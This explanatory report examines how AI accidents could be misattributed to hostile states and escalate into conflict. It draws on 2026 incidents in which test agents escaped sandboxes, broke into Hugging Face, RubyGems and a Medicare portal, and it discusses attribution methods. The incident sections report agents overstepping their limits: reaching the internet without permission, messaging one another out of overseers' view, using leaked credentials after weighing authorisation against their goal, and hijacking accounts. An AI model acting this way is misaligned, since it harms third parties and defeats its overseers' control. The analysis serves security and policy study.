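# Escalation risk from blaming a hostile state for an AI accident

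## What does it mean to blame a state for an AI accident?

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes and that nobody intended. It may result from a malfunction, a human error in setting up the system, or the system using the freedom its makers gave it in an unforeseen way. The accidents that concern diplomats mostly involve AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code and web access. An agent that goes wrong can break into other people's computers, as spies and foreign militaries do. A government that finds one in its networks may blame a rival state and act on that belief. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), described the worry as AI systems causing hostile actions "without a political decision behind them".

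In a hypothetical case, a private American laboratory is testing an agent on a hard programming task, using a machine that was mistakenly left connected to the internet. While working on the task, the agent breaks into the payment system of an allied European government, and wages and pensions stop. The European government is in the second week of a naval standoff with a rival state. The agent has used stolen passwords and rented servers in three countries, and for five days nobody, including the laboratory, knows where the intrusion came from.

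### From incident to counter-response

The laboratory's mistake leads to a conflict between states only if something goes wrong at each of seven steps: incident, detection, suspicion, attribution, public accusation, response and counter-response.

The incident can happen only if the agent has more access than its task requires. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) sort AI failures into three groups. In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its operator wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system as it runs. The payment case is a failure of specification, because nobody ruled out breaking into other people's machines, and of assurance, because nobody was monitoring the agent.

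Detection goes wrong because the finance ministry notices and the laboratory does not. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a small version of this problem, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with requests. The company sees the traffic but cannot link it to the account behind it. It is also plausible that the laboratory would notice nothing for five days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes tabletop exercises from April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, in which monitoring and response lagged well behind the models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing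 who or what the intruder was.

When an ally's pension payments stop during a standoff, officials readily suspect the hostile state because it has an obvious motive. It is a mistake to treat that motive as a substitute for evidence. Investigators must then work out who was responsible, and they go wrong if they ask only which hostile group best fits the traces. Stolen passwords and rented servers are consistent with most such groups, but also with an AI agent that acquired both while carrying out its task.

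A public accusation makes the judgement hard to take back. In a scenario from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the accused state issues a blanket denial and calls the charge politically motivated. A guilty state would do the same, so the accuser learns almost nothing from the denial.

The response goes wrong if it comes before the fifth day, when the laboratory reads its own logs, or if the government takes a measure it cannot undo. The rival knows that it did nothing and that someone has just hit it, which is reason enough to retaliate. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, observes that escalation easily reinforces itself whatever the trigger, because not losing becomes a goal once a crisis has started. By then the laboratory's confession may do little to settle the crisis, because the two states now have a real quarrel.

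If each of the six steps after the incident went wrong half the time, independently of the others, only one incident in 64 would run to the end of the chain. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but that truly inadvertent wars have historically been rare. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because in a crisis officials suspect the rival sooner, accuse it on less evidence and feel more pressure to respond, so the steps tend to go wrong together. A crisis can also skip steps. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI-enabled activity below the level of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages in between.

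### Three senses of attribution

Attribution is deciding who is responsible for an incident. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, described it as "ascribing agency to an agent", which is harder to apply now that the agent may be software.

Blaming a state can mean three different things, which *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes as technical, legal and political attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic tools to establish where an operation came from, what methods it used and what infrastructure it ran on. Legal attribution assigns the act to a state under the international rules on state responsibility, which cover the state's own organs and private parties who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Political attribution is a declaration that a certain state did it, often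 based on intelligence.

Lin adds in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that investigators may be trying to identify a machine, the person at the keyboard, or the party ultimately responsible. In the payment case nobody was at the keyboard, so investigators who trace the servers have to link a machine directly to a responsible party, without a person whose employer or habits could provide clues.

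A political accusation cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that a wronged state may take against the state responsible. Chen and colleagues explain that the accuser needs a wrongful act that the law attributes to that state. But Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Terminological Precision and International Cyber Law* (2021) that a state breaks no rule of international law by accusing another on weak evidence, or even by making an accusation it knows to be false. A government also doesn't need legal attribution for retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions. It can therefore accuse another state and impose lawful sanctions on a political judgement alone. Force in self-defence requires an "armed attack", which is a much higher threshold.

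In a 2019 statement reproduced by the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia said that an accuser should be held to "what is reasonable" rather than to absolute certainty. That standard is sensible for a country that suffers real cyber operations and will never get a confession, but it leaves room for misattribution. Misattribution can mean naming the wrong actor, or naming the right actor and wrongly assuming intent.

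### Three errors and their opposite

In the payment case, officials mistake an accident for a state's attack. The problem is harder when the evidence correctly points to the rival's territory. Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, relays security expert Bruce Schneier's question about what sort of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators could have correctly traced the break-in to a Chinese company, but it would have been wrong to blame the Chinese state on that basis alone. The law attributes a company's act to the state only if the state directed or controlled the act, or the company was exercising governmental authority.

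An accuser's own AI tool can also produce false evidence against a state. CNN reported such a case, which AFP summarised in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship earlier in 2026 because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the material, and the military called off the operation once officials discovered the error. The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the US nearly intercepted the ship on a false suspicion, without any incident beforehand.

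Published material can contain the same kind of error. Scroll.in reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources an AI model had invented. Analysts elsewhere read such reports and can mistake an invented source for independent support in their own assessments.

An AI agent may also belong to a state but go beyond its orders. An accuser who calls this a deliberate attack is right about where it came from but wrong about the state's intent. The law still gives the accused state little protection. Chen and colleagues write that a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority, and give the example of a military cyber officer who disables another country's power grid without authorisation. The state would presumably also be responsible if the officer were using an AI agent, although Chen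 and colleagues note that AI obscures the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally depends.

Governments have already blamed states for unintended harm. Martin calls two destructive programs from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, "malicious accidents". Nobody thinks North Korea meant WannaCry to hit British hospitals, or that Russia meant NotPetya to close a chocolate factory in Tasmania, but Western governments blamed both states. Both operations were hostile from the start and only their reach was unintended, so they are a poor precedent for an AI agent on a harmless mission. Holding the agent's owner to account still seems fair, and the danger is in what the victim infers about the owner's next move.

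A scenario in Arnold and Toner shows how bad that inference can be. An American missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The commanders know whose missiles these are and are wrong only about why they were fired, so forensic work on the missiles' origin would not help them. Only an explanation from Washington could, and Szarejko and Arquilla (2021), in *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, point out that a state may not believe a claim of accident even when it is true.

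The opposite error is to dismiss an attack as an accident. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model. Someone corrupts the stored information that several agents use, the agents behave badly, and investigators blame the model. They then repair the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. A state that disguised its operations as runaway software would benefit from this mistake.

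Let *p* be the probability that the incident is an attack, *F* the harm from retaliating against an innocent state, and *M* the harm from letting a real attack pass. Retaliation has the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). A government that considers the two harms equal should wait until an attack is more likely than not. One that considers a missed attack four times as harmful will retaliate at a probability of 20 per cent, and at that probability it will be wrong four times in five. Requiring more proof or more time protects guilty rivals as well as innocent ones. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes, but with the same evidence, a government can make one less likely only by making the other more likely.

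### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers important. It is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses that threshold, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as when United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950 and China entered the war. It is accidental when it starts with something nobody meant to do. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

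The payment case involves all three. The break-in is an accident and the retaliation is deliberate. The retaliation is also inadvertently escalatory, because the government that orders it believes it is responding to an attack, while the rival sees an unprovoked one. Threats of punishment can deter a government from choosing to escalate, but they can't deter a break-in that no government chose. When two states each believe the other started the conflict, further threats are likely to confirm that belief.

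### What a national-security framing changes

Officials can treat a failed payment system as a fault, a crime or a threat to national security, and their choice affects who leads the inquiry. In November 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread uncontrollably to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. "We are currently under attack," a Berkeley scientist warned on a bulletin board that night. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, system administrators and researchers, most of them strangers to one another, took the code apart and worked out what it was. In a national-security case, the lead tends to pass to intelligence and defence officials, who are trained to deal with adversaries. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recommends involving a wider group,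 including the private sector, academia, diplomats and lawyers, and stating the degree of confidence in the findings. It also wants states to cooperate across borders to prevent "escalatory mis-attribution".

Blaming a state also increases secrecy. Canada's position in the CCDCOE collection is that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. Governments have good reason to keep that freedom, since publishing the evidence can expose how they gathered it. In the payment case, secrecy is a serious drawback because only people at the laboratory could recognise the agent's traces, and a classified inquiry may never show them the traces.

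The framing also changes which explanations officials consider first. When an intruder took about 2,000 US military computers offline in 2001 and 2002, the Pentagon asked who was targeting the United States and who should face retribution. Szarejko and Arquilla recount that the culprit was Gary McKinnon, a Briton reportedly looking for evidence of unidentified flying objects. They see the greatest risk where states fear underreacting more than overreacting. In the arithmetic above, that fear means a large *M* and a low bar for retaliation. Word choice can lower the bar further. Schmitt warns in the Lieber Institute piece that calling every hostile cyber operation an "attack" misleads people about the responses open to the victim.

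When an incident involves an AI agent, some evidence suggests looking first for an ordinary mistake by the agent rather than an attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline, alongside a matched control that lacks only the blamed cause. The system reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

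That result does not apply directly to a finance ministry in a crisis, because the ministry does not yet know that an AI agent is involved, and hostile states do attack civilian systems. Martin notes that in the same weeks as the AI testing accidents of 2026, Iran was widely believed to have got into the civilian water supply in Minnesota. An official who always assumed an accident would miss cases like that one. But asking the AI laboratories to check their logs on the first day takes little effort, and in the payment case it would have resolved the matter.

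## Has an AI failure already looked like a hostile act?

At least twice in 2026, people who investigated the work of runaway AI agents took it for a deliberate attack. This happened in May at RubyGems, a public library of code in the Ruby programming language, and in July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both times the agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and nobody there had told them to attack either target. Nobody seems to have publicly blamed a state. An AI error came closer to causing a clash between states that spring, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship, but in that case no agent had broken into anything.

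### Who knew what about Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into practice targets, to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

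OpenAI had several warnings. It wrote in its technical report of 26 August that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the people on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

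Agents were back on the internet the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents used other outside services first and broke into Hugging Face's own systems from 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the whole operation to a system of AI agents, which carried it out in more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company did not know which model drove the agents. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and named no suspect.

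Hugging Face wrongly assumed that someone had chosen to attack it. It thought the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither explanation covered a laboratory that had switched off the safeguards for its own test and lost control of the agents.

The open-weight guess could also have led an official to suspect China, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Forlini recounts that Hugging Face's own investigators switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai after Anthropic's models refused much of the work of analysing the attack. Anyone in any country could have used such a model, so a model's country of origin is very weak evidence of its user's nationality.

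On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own research systems, and the security team traced the activity to ExploitGym. OpenAI maintains that nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July after finding Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

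The two companies identified the culprit by comparing their evidence. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, because OpenAI might have been another victim or someone might have wanted to frame it. OpenAI could rule out both possibilities because it also had records of what its agents had done. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify the culprit, compared with five for the laboratory in the payment case, even though the victim had published an account of the break-in and was willing to talk.

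Hugging Face's logs contained some evidence about intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, noticed that the agent had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Forlini quotes Carreira as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira is probably right, but a spy who wanted to stay hidden would also avoid breaking things.

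The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI has, is better evidence. In the extracts OpenAI published, the agents are clearly trying to get test answers. Less reassuringly, one agent reasoned that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", considered that this was arguably unauthorised, and then weighed that against its goal.

### Incidents that came to light months later

The RubyGems case shows that a competent investigator can read a lot of intent into an accident. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a library where programmers share packages of code. A member of the RubyGems security team called it a "major malicious attack", and the library closed new sign-ups for four days. Many of the packages collected pages from the websites of three London councils (Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark), mostly public meeting calendars and agendas.

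Security firms could not identify a motive for the campaign. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, considered four explanations on 13 May: spam, a prototype of a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of how to abuse such libraries, and an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The scraper was close to the truth. But Edwards also saw "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" in the code, read the use of several access keys as strategic, and suggested that the attacker might want to "demonstrate capability against government infrastructure". These inferences would be fair if a human had written the code, but a language model can produce expert-looking code for a trivial task.

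Another advisory, Hive Pro's *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign*, described a sophisticated operation to steal "sensitive government data" from the United Kingdom. A British official who read it during a quarrel with Moscow would have had good reason to suspect espionage. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that one of the agents had labelled its own script a "malicious crawler". An investigator could easily have taken that label as an admission of malicious intent.

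Four months passed before outside researchers identified the source. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx set out their case on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). A detection tool classed the code as AI-written, and hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names. The packages also resembled the work of agents that had taken over disused wikis, and OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

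The "oai" names had been public since 8 May, but anyone wanting to frame OpenAI could have chosen them. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, and it is harder to fake than the names. OpenAI then largely settled the question when it told the Wall Street Journal that the agents were not supposed to have web access and had turned RubyGems into a makeshift browser (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*).

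Kitts and colleagues reported that the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI had reportedly not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thinks that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the July intrusion, or it knew and said nothing. Either possibility would make it harder for a government to resolve a doubtful case by asking the laboratories to check their logs. The government should still ask, but it can't treat "we found nothing" as proof that no laboratory was involved.

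OpenAI says that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and that other agents found six more on 26 May and used them to set up pages on the site. The company has no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in. On 16 September, a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), added that researchers had found the agents hijacking user accounts and testing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. A week earlier, Nolan (2026) had reported further discoveries in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

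In Australia, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare reached non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, this happened on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public two weeks later. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Albanese raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Some of the delay arose within the Australian government, judging by the emails and texts behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

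After the notice, OpenAI and the Australian government still disagreed about what had happened. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining his claim in late September. Both sides said they had no evidence that the model reached personal records.

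Other laboratories had accidents during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

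The table counts each delay from the first day of the activity, except for RubyGems, where it counts from the main wave of packages.

| Case (2026) | Event | Correct attribution | Delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11–12 May | 11 September, by outside researchers | 123 days | Accident taken for a deliberate attack |
| Hugging Face, early probing | From 13 May | 26 August (OpenAI) to 16 September (researchers) | 105–126 days | Late discovery; no known accusation |
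| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, by OpenAI's notice | 84 days | Late notice; no known misattribution |
| Hugging Face, break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July privately, 21 July publicly | 9–10 days | Accident taken for a deliberate attack |
| Chinese ship | Spring | Before the boarding; exact date not public | Unknown | False evidence from the accuser's own AI tool |

OpenAI solved the July break-in much faster than the others because it and the victim were both investigating at the time. Its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems, which set off its alarm. A laboratory whose agent damages only other people's systems may get no such alarm. The table also makes the laboratories look better than they are, because it can include only incidents that someone eventually explained. An AI accident that investigators attributed to an unknown attacker or a hostile state would not appear in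 it.

### The Chinese ship

The ship episode began when an analyst for US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot a question while the United States was at war with Iran. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story some months later, on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's four anonymous sources described.

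The analyst gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made readers think the analysis had gone through the usual process.

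Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. The operation stopped only because officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. CNN also reported that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated material, so it is hard to know whether a rule required the closer look or someone happened to be careful.

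No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond, The Straits Times reported. Having four sources makes the account more credible than having one would, but outsiders can't tell how independent those sources are.

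Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the public was so absorbed by runaway agents that it hardly noticed the episode, and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. The complaint is fair, but the argument leaves out several decisions that Washington and Beijing would have had to make between a boarding and a nuclear war. Still, the episode is the only one of these cases in which a military had begun to act against another country's ship.

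### Did anyone blame a state?

Apparently nobody publicly blamed a hostile state for any of these incidents. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" but did not suggest who it was. None of Edwards's four explanations for the RubyGems packages involved a government, and Hive Pro's summary identifies the British government sector as the target without naming a perpetrator. Albanese already knew that the agent was OpenAI's when he first spoke about the Medicare portal. In the ship episode, the American suspicion was not known outside the military until after officials had corrected it.

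Between 16 and 21 July, someone in government may well have privately wondered whether China or Russia was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. The FBI declined to comment to Fortune on the case, and intelligence services don't publish the hypotheses they discard.

The Hugging Face and RubyGems cases stopped at suspicion, one of the seven steps from incident to counter-response. The victims believed there was an attacker but did not attribute the attack to a country. They had little reason to, since neither could impose sanctions or retaliate and both had users who wanted working services again. In the ship episode, there was no incident or public accusation, and a false suspicion led directly to the first moves of a response.

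These cases are weak evidence that governments would handle an AI accident calmly, because none of them required a government to decide, during a confrontation, who had damaged its systems. Australia, the only government known to be a victim, got its explanation from the company responsible.

### If the victim had been a ministry in a rival country

Suppose the model researching Australia's healthcare costs had instead been researching China's, and had entered a non-public system at a ministry in Beijing. Only its research question would have needed to be different. Suppose also that the ministry noticed the intrusion in June, long before OpenAI did.

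The ministry would probably not have published a disclosure like Hugging Face's, because governments often keep quiet about intrusions to hide a weakness or to watch what the intruder does next. OpenAI would have had no public notice to compare with its own records. It might eventually have found the intrusion, as it found the Australian one, but for those 84 days the ministry would have had only its own explanation of the intrusion.

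Contact would also have been harder. On 20 July OpenAI could get in touch with Hugging Face directly because the two companies already did business. An American laboratory that found a Chinese ministry's credentials in its files would have to consult lawyers and probably officials in Washington, some of whom may see intelligence value in saying nothing. The ministry would have to tell an American company which of its credentials were missing, because comparing credentials solved the July case. The US-China channel agreed in September 2026 did not yet exist.

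The same evidence would also have meant something different to a Chinese investigator. When Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server, it helped the two companies recognise a shared problem. A Chinese investigator would have had correct technical evidence of an American source, and would then have had to decide whether OpenAI had acted for the American government. If the intruder had come from a test like ExploitGym, the honest explanation would be that an American company had switched off the safeguards on its best hacking model, set it to work on practice targets and lost track of it. That explanation would sound like a cover story, even though it is roughly what happened in July.

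OpenAI could offer the agents' written reasoning as proof. Hugging Face had little reason to doubt those records, since OpenAI was admitting fault, but the ministry would have to trust files that the suspect had selected and could have altered. Australia, an American ally, accepted that the intruder was a company's stray model and still disputed what it had done on the server. Beijing would have less reason to accept that a stray model was responsible, and it would presumably complain to Washington instead of to OpenAI.

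A stray agent in a statistics portal would not necessarily start a war, since states spy on one another all the time and usually put up with it. If the agent took only aggregate health figures, the ministry would most likely close the hole quietly and add the episode to its list of American operations. That would avoid a public accusation that later had to be withdrawn, but it would leave the mistake uncorrected. The mistake would matter more if the agent had disabled something, as in the payment case, or if the 84 days had overlapped with a confrontation over Taiwan. China might then have retaliated in secret before OpenAI's notice arrived, and the retaliation would look to American investigators like an unprovoked attack.

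## How do investigators decide who caused a digital incident, and where do they go wrong?

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the July break-in by comparing their records. Most victims have no such partner and must reason from the traces the intruder left. Rid and Buchanan's 2015 study of how experts do this divides the work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts establish how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of group could have run it. At the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible and why. Zeltser's guide for practitioners, *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, still uses these levels.

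Forensic work helps least in establishing what an intruder wanted, which is what a government considering retaliation most needs to know. Log files can show which password the intruder used, for example, but they seldom show the motive.

### Traces, tools and infrastructure

An investigation usually starts with an "indicator of compromise", a sign that someone has entered a network without permission. It may be a single item, such as an internet address or a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that lets analysts recognise the same malicious program elsewhere. It may also be a pattern of behaviour, such as fake emails to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote logins. A pattern can point to a particular group if analysts have seen that group behave that way before.

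Intruders also need computers to work from, which they may hijack, rent or own. Investigators can trace rented servers, like those in the payment case, to the hosting company's registration records. Groups often reuse servers to save effort, so a server that turns up in two operations suggests that the same people ran both. But that link identifies a state only if somebody attributed the earlier operation correctly, and any mistake carries over to the new case.

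Investigators can also use rare code to identify who wrote it, but finding widely used malicious software tells them almost nothing about who used it. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and a spying program called Duqu had the same developers, because the two shared key components that were not widely available.

### Habits and mistakes

Investigators use hackers' working hours as a clue to where they are based. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers whose control servers, according to the indictment, were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. CrowdStrike, a security company, placed another campaign in Russia because the attackers had prepared most of their software during the Russian working day. Language can also be a clue. Kaspersky, a Russian security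 company, found Spanish slang in a spying program whose control servers were mostly in countries where people don't speak Spanish. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake, though investigators still use them to support a theory.

Some of the most convincing public evidence comes from attackers' carelessness. A CrowdStrike researcher traced the nickname "cpyy" from a set of break-ins to registration data, then to a real person and that person's online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a Shanghai building that turned out to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. An AI agent has no personal life to leave this kind of evidence, although the people who set it up might leave some.

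### Motive and secret intelligence

Analysts also look at what the intruder went after. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. The political setting can narrow the list further, but it can also make investigators see what they expect. Rid and Buchanan illustrate this with Shamoon, a program that disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. If Saudi investigators had found that the culprits were Shia activists inside the kingdom, they might have assumed that Iran gave the orders, even without evidence of a link.

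Investigators can't reliably infer motive from damage, because intruders often don't understand the systems they have entered. In Rid and Buchanan's example, a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident caused by someone looking around. The accidental power cut is the closest to the payment case, except that a human intruder had decided to break into the power system.

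Secret intelligence can supply evidence missing from computer logs. In the late 1990s, spies broke into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in a campaign called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military analysts then added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

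In the payment case, this kind of intelligence might be the best protection against a mistake. An intercepted call in which the rival's officers ask one another who did it would be strong evidence of innocence. Silence would be much weaker evidence either way, since a guilty service would try to keep quiet and an innocent one might have nothing to discuss.

### What "high confidence" means

Before investigators share their judgement outside the organisation, senior officials should look for weak assumptions and ask for other explanations. If the stakes are high enough, they can have a separate team repeat the whole analysis. This takes time, and Rid and Buchanan point out that in a crisis political events may move faster than the investigation.

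Analysts then state how sure they are. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts the scale that American intelligence agencies use, defines "high confidence" as sound reasoning, consistent reports from several good sources and few gaps. The term describes the quality of the case and is not a percentage. Analysts express likelihood separately, and words such as "likely" do not come from statistics either. An annotated copy of *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), a declassified American assessment, says this about its own judgements.

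*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states only sometimes offered evidence when they publicly accused another state, and gave a level of confidence in only a few cases. People can also infer an accusation that an official did not explicitly make. In a speech in October 2012, US defence secretary Leon Panetta described the Shamoon malware and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. He offered no evidence of a connection, but the international press widely understood the speech as blaming Iran.

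When software acts with some independence, a single statement of confidence can also cover too many questions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and a finding on one does not settle the others. In the payment case, investigators could be almost certain that an American laboratory deployed the agent, even though nobody commanded the break-in.

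### What AI agents change

Evidence that an intruder used AI now does little to identify the intruder. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as assuming that every hostile group uses it. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that both state-linked and criminal groups had built AI into their methods. Both kinds of group can also download the same attack tools. Google has seen hackers use two free ones, CAIRN and PentAGI, against targets that included an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

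Skill and speed have also, for some time, been getting less reliable as evidence that only a major power could have carried out an attack. An expert intrusion that moved smoothly from entry to theft used to suggest a government or a very good criminal group. Anthropic found in an analysis of misuse of its models that the ability to work across every stage of an attack no longer distinguishes the most sophisticated users. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect criminal groups to become capable of operations that once took a state's resources, and individuals to become capable of those that once took a criminal group. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) adds that less capable states would also benefit.

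Agents also lack the habits that gave the Chinese officers away. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) note in *When AI Agents Attack* that investigators built their methods around how human adversaries behave, and that agents can add false signals of their own. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents averaged one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, according to the timeline that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, so nobody could infer a time zone from their pace. Agents can also write new code for each target, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the fingerprints that analysts collect to go out of date faster.

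These changes make attribution harder, but agents can be careless about hiding their tracks. Hugging Face could reconstruct the break-in in such detail because it obtained logs from an outside server the agents had used as their base.

The company that runs the model may have an even better record, because it can see which account was using the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes matching that record to what the victim saw by feeding the agent a distinctive piece of text, such as an invented reference number, and asking the provider to search its logs for that text over a short period. This works only if the agent is still reading what the victim shows it. It also fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because there is no outside provider to ask.

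AI providers' logs have already helped to link an attack to a state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations in which its Claude Code agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on the company's own platform. The paper warned in February 2026 that the US government had "no systematic way" to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

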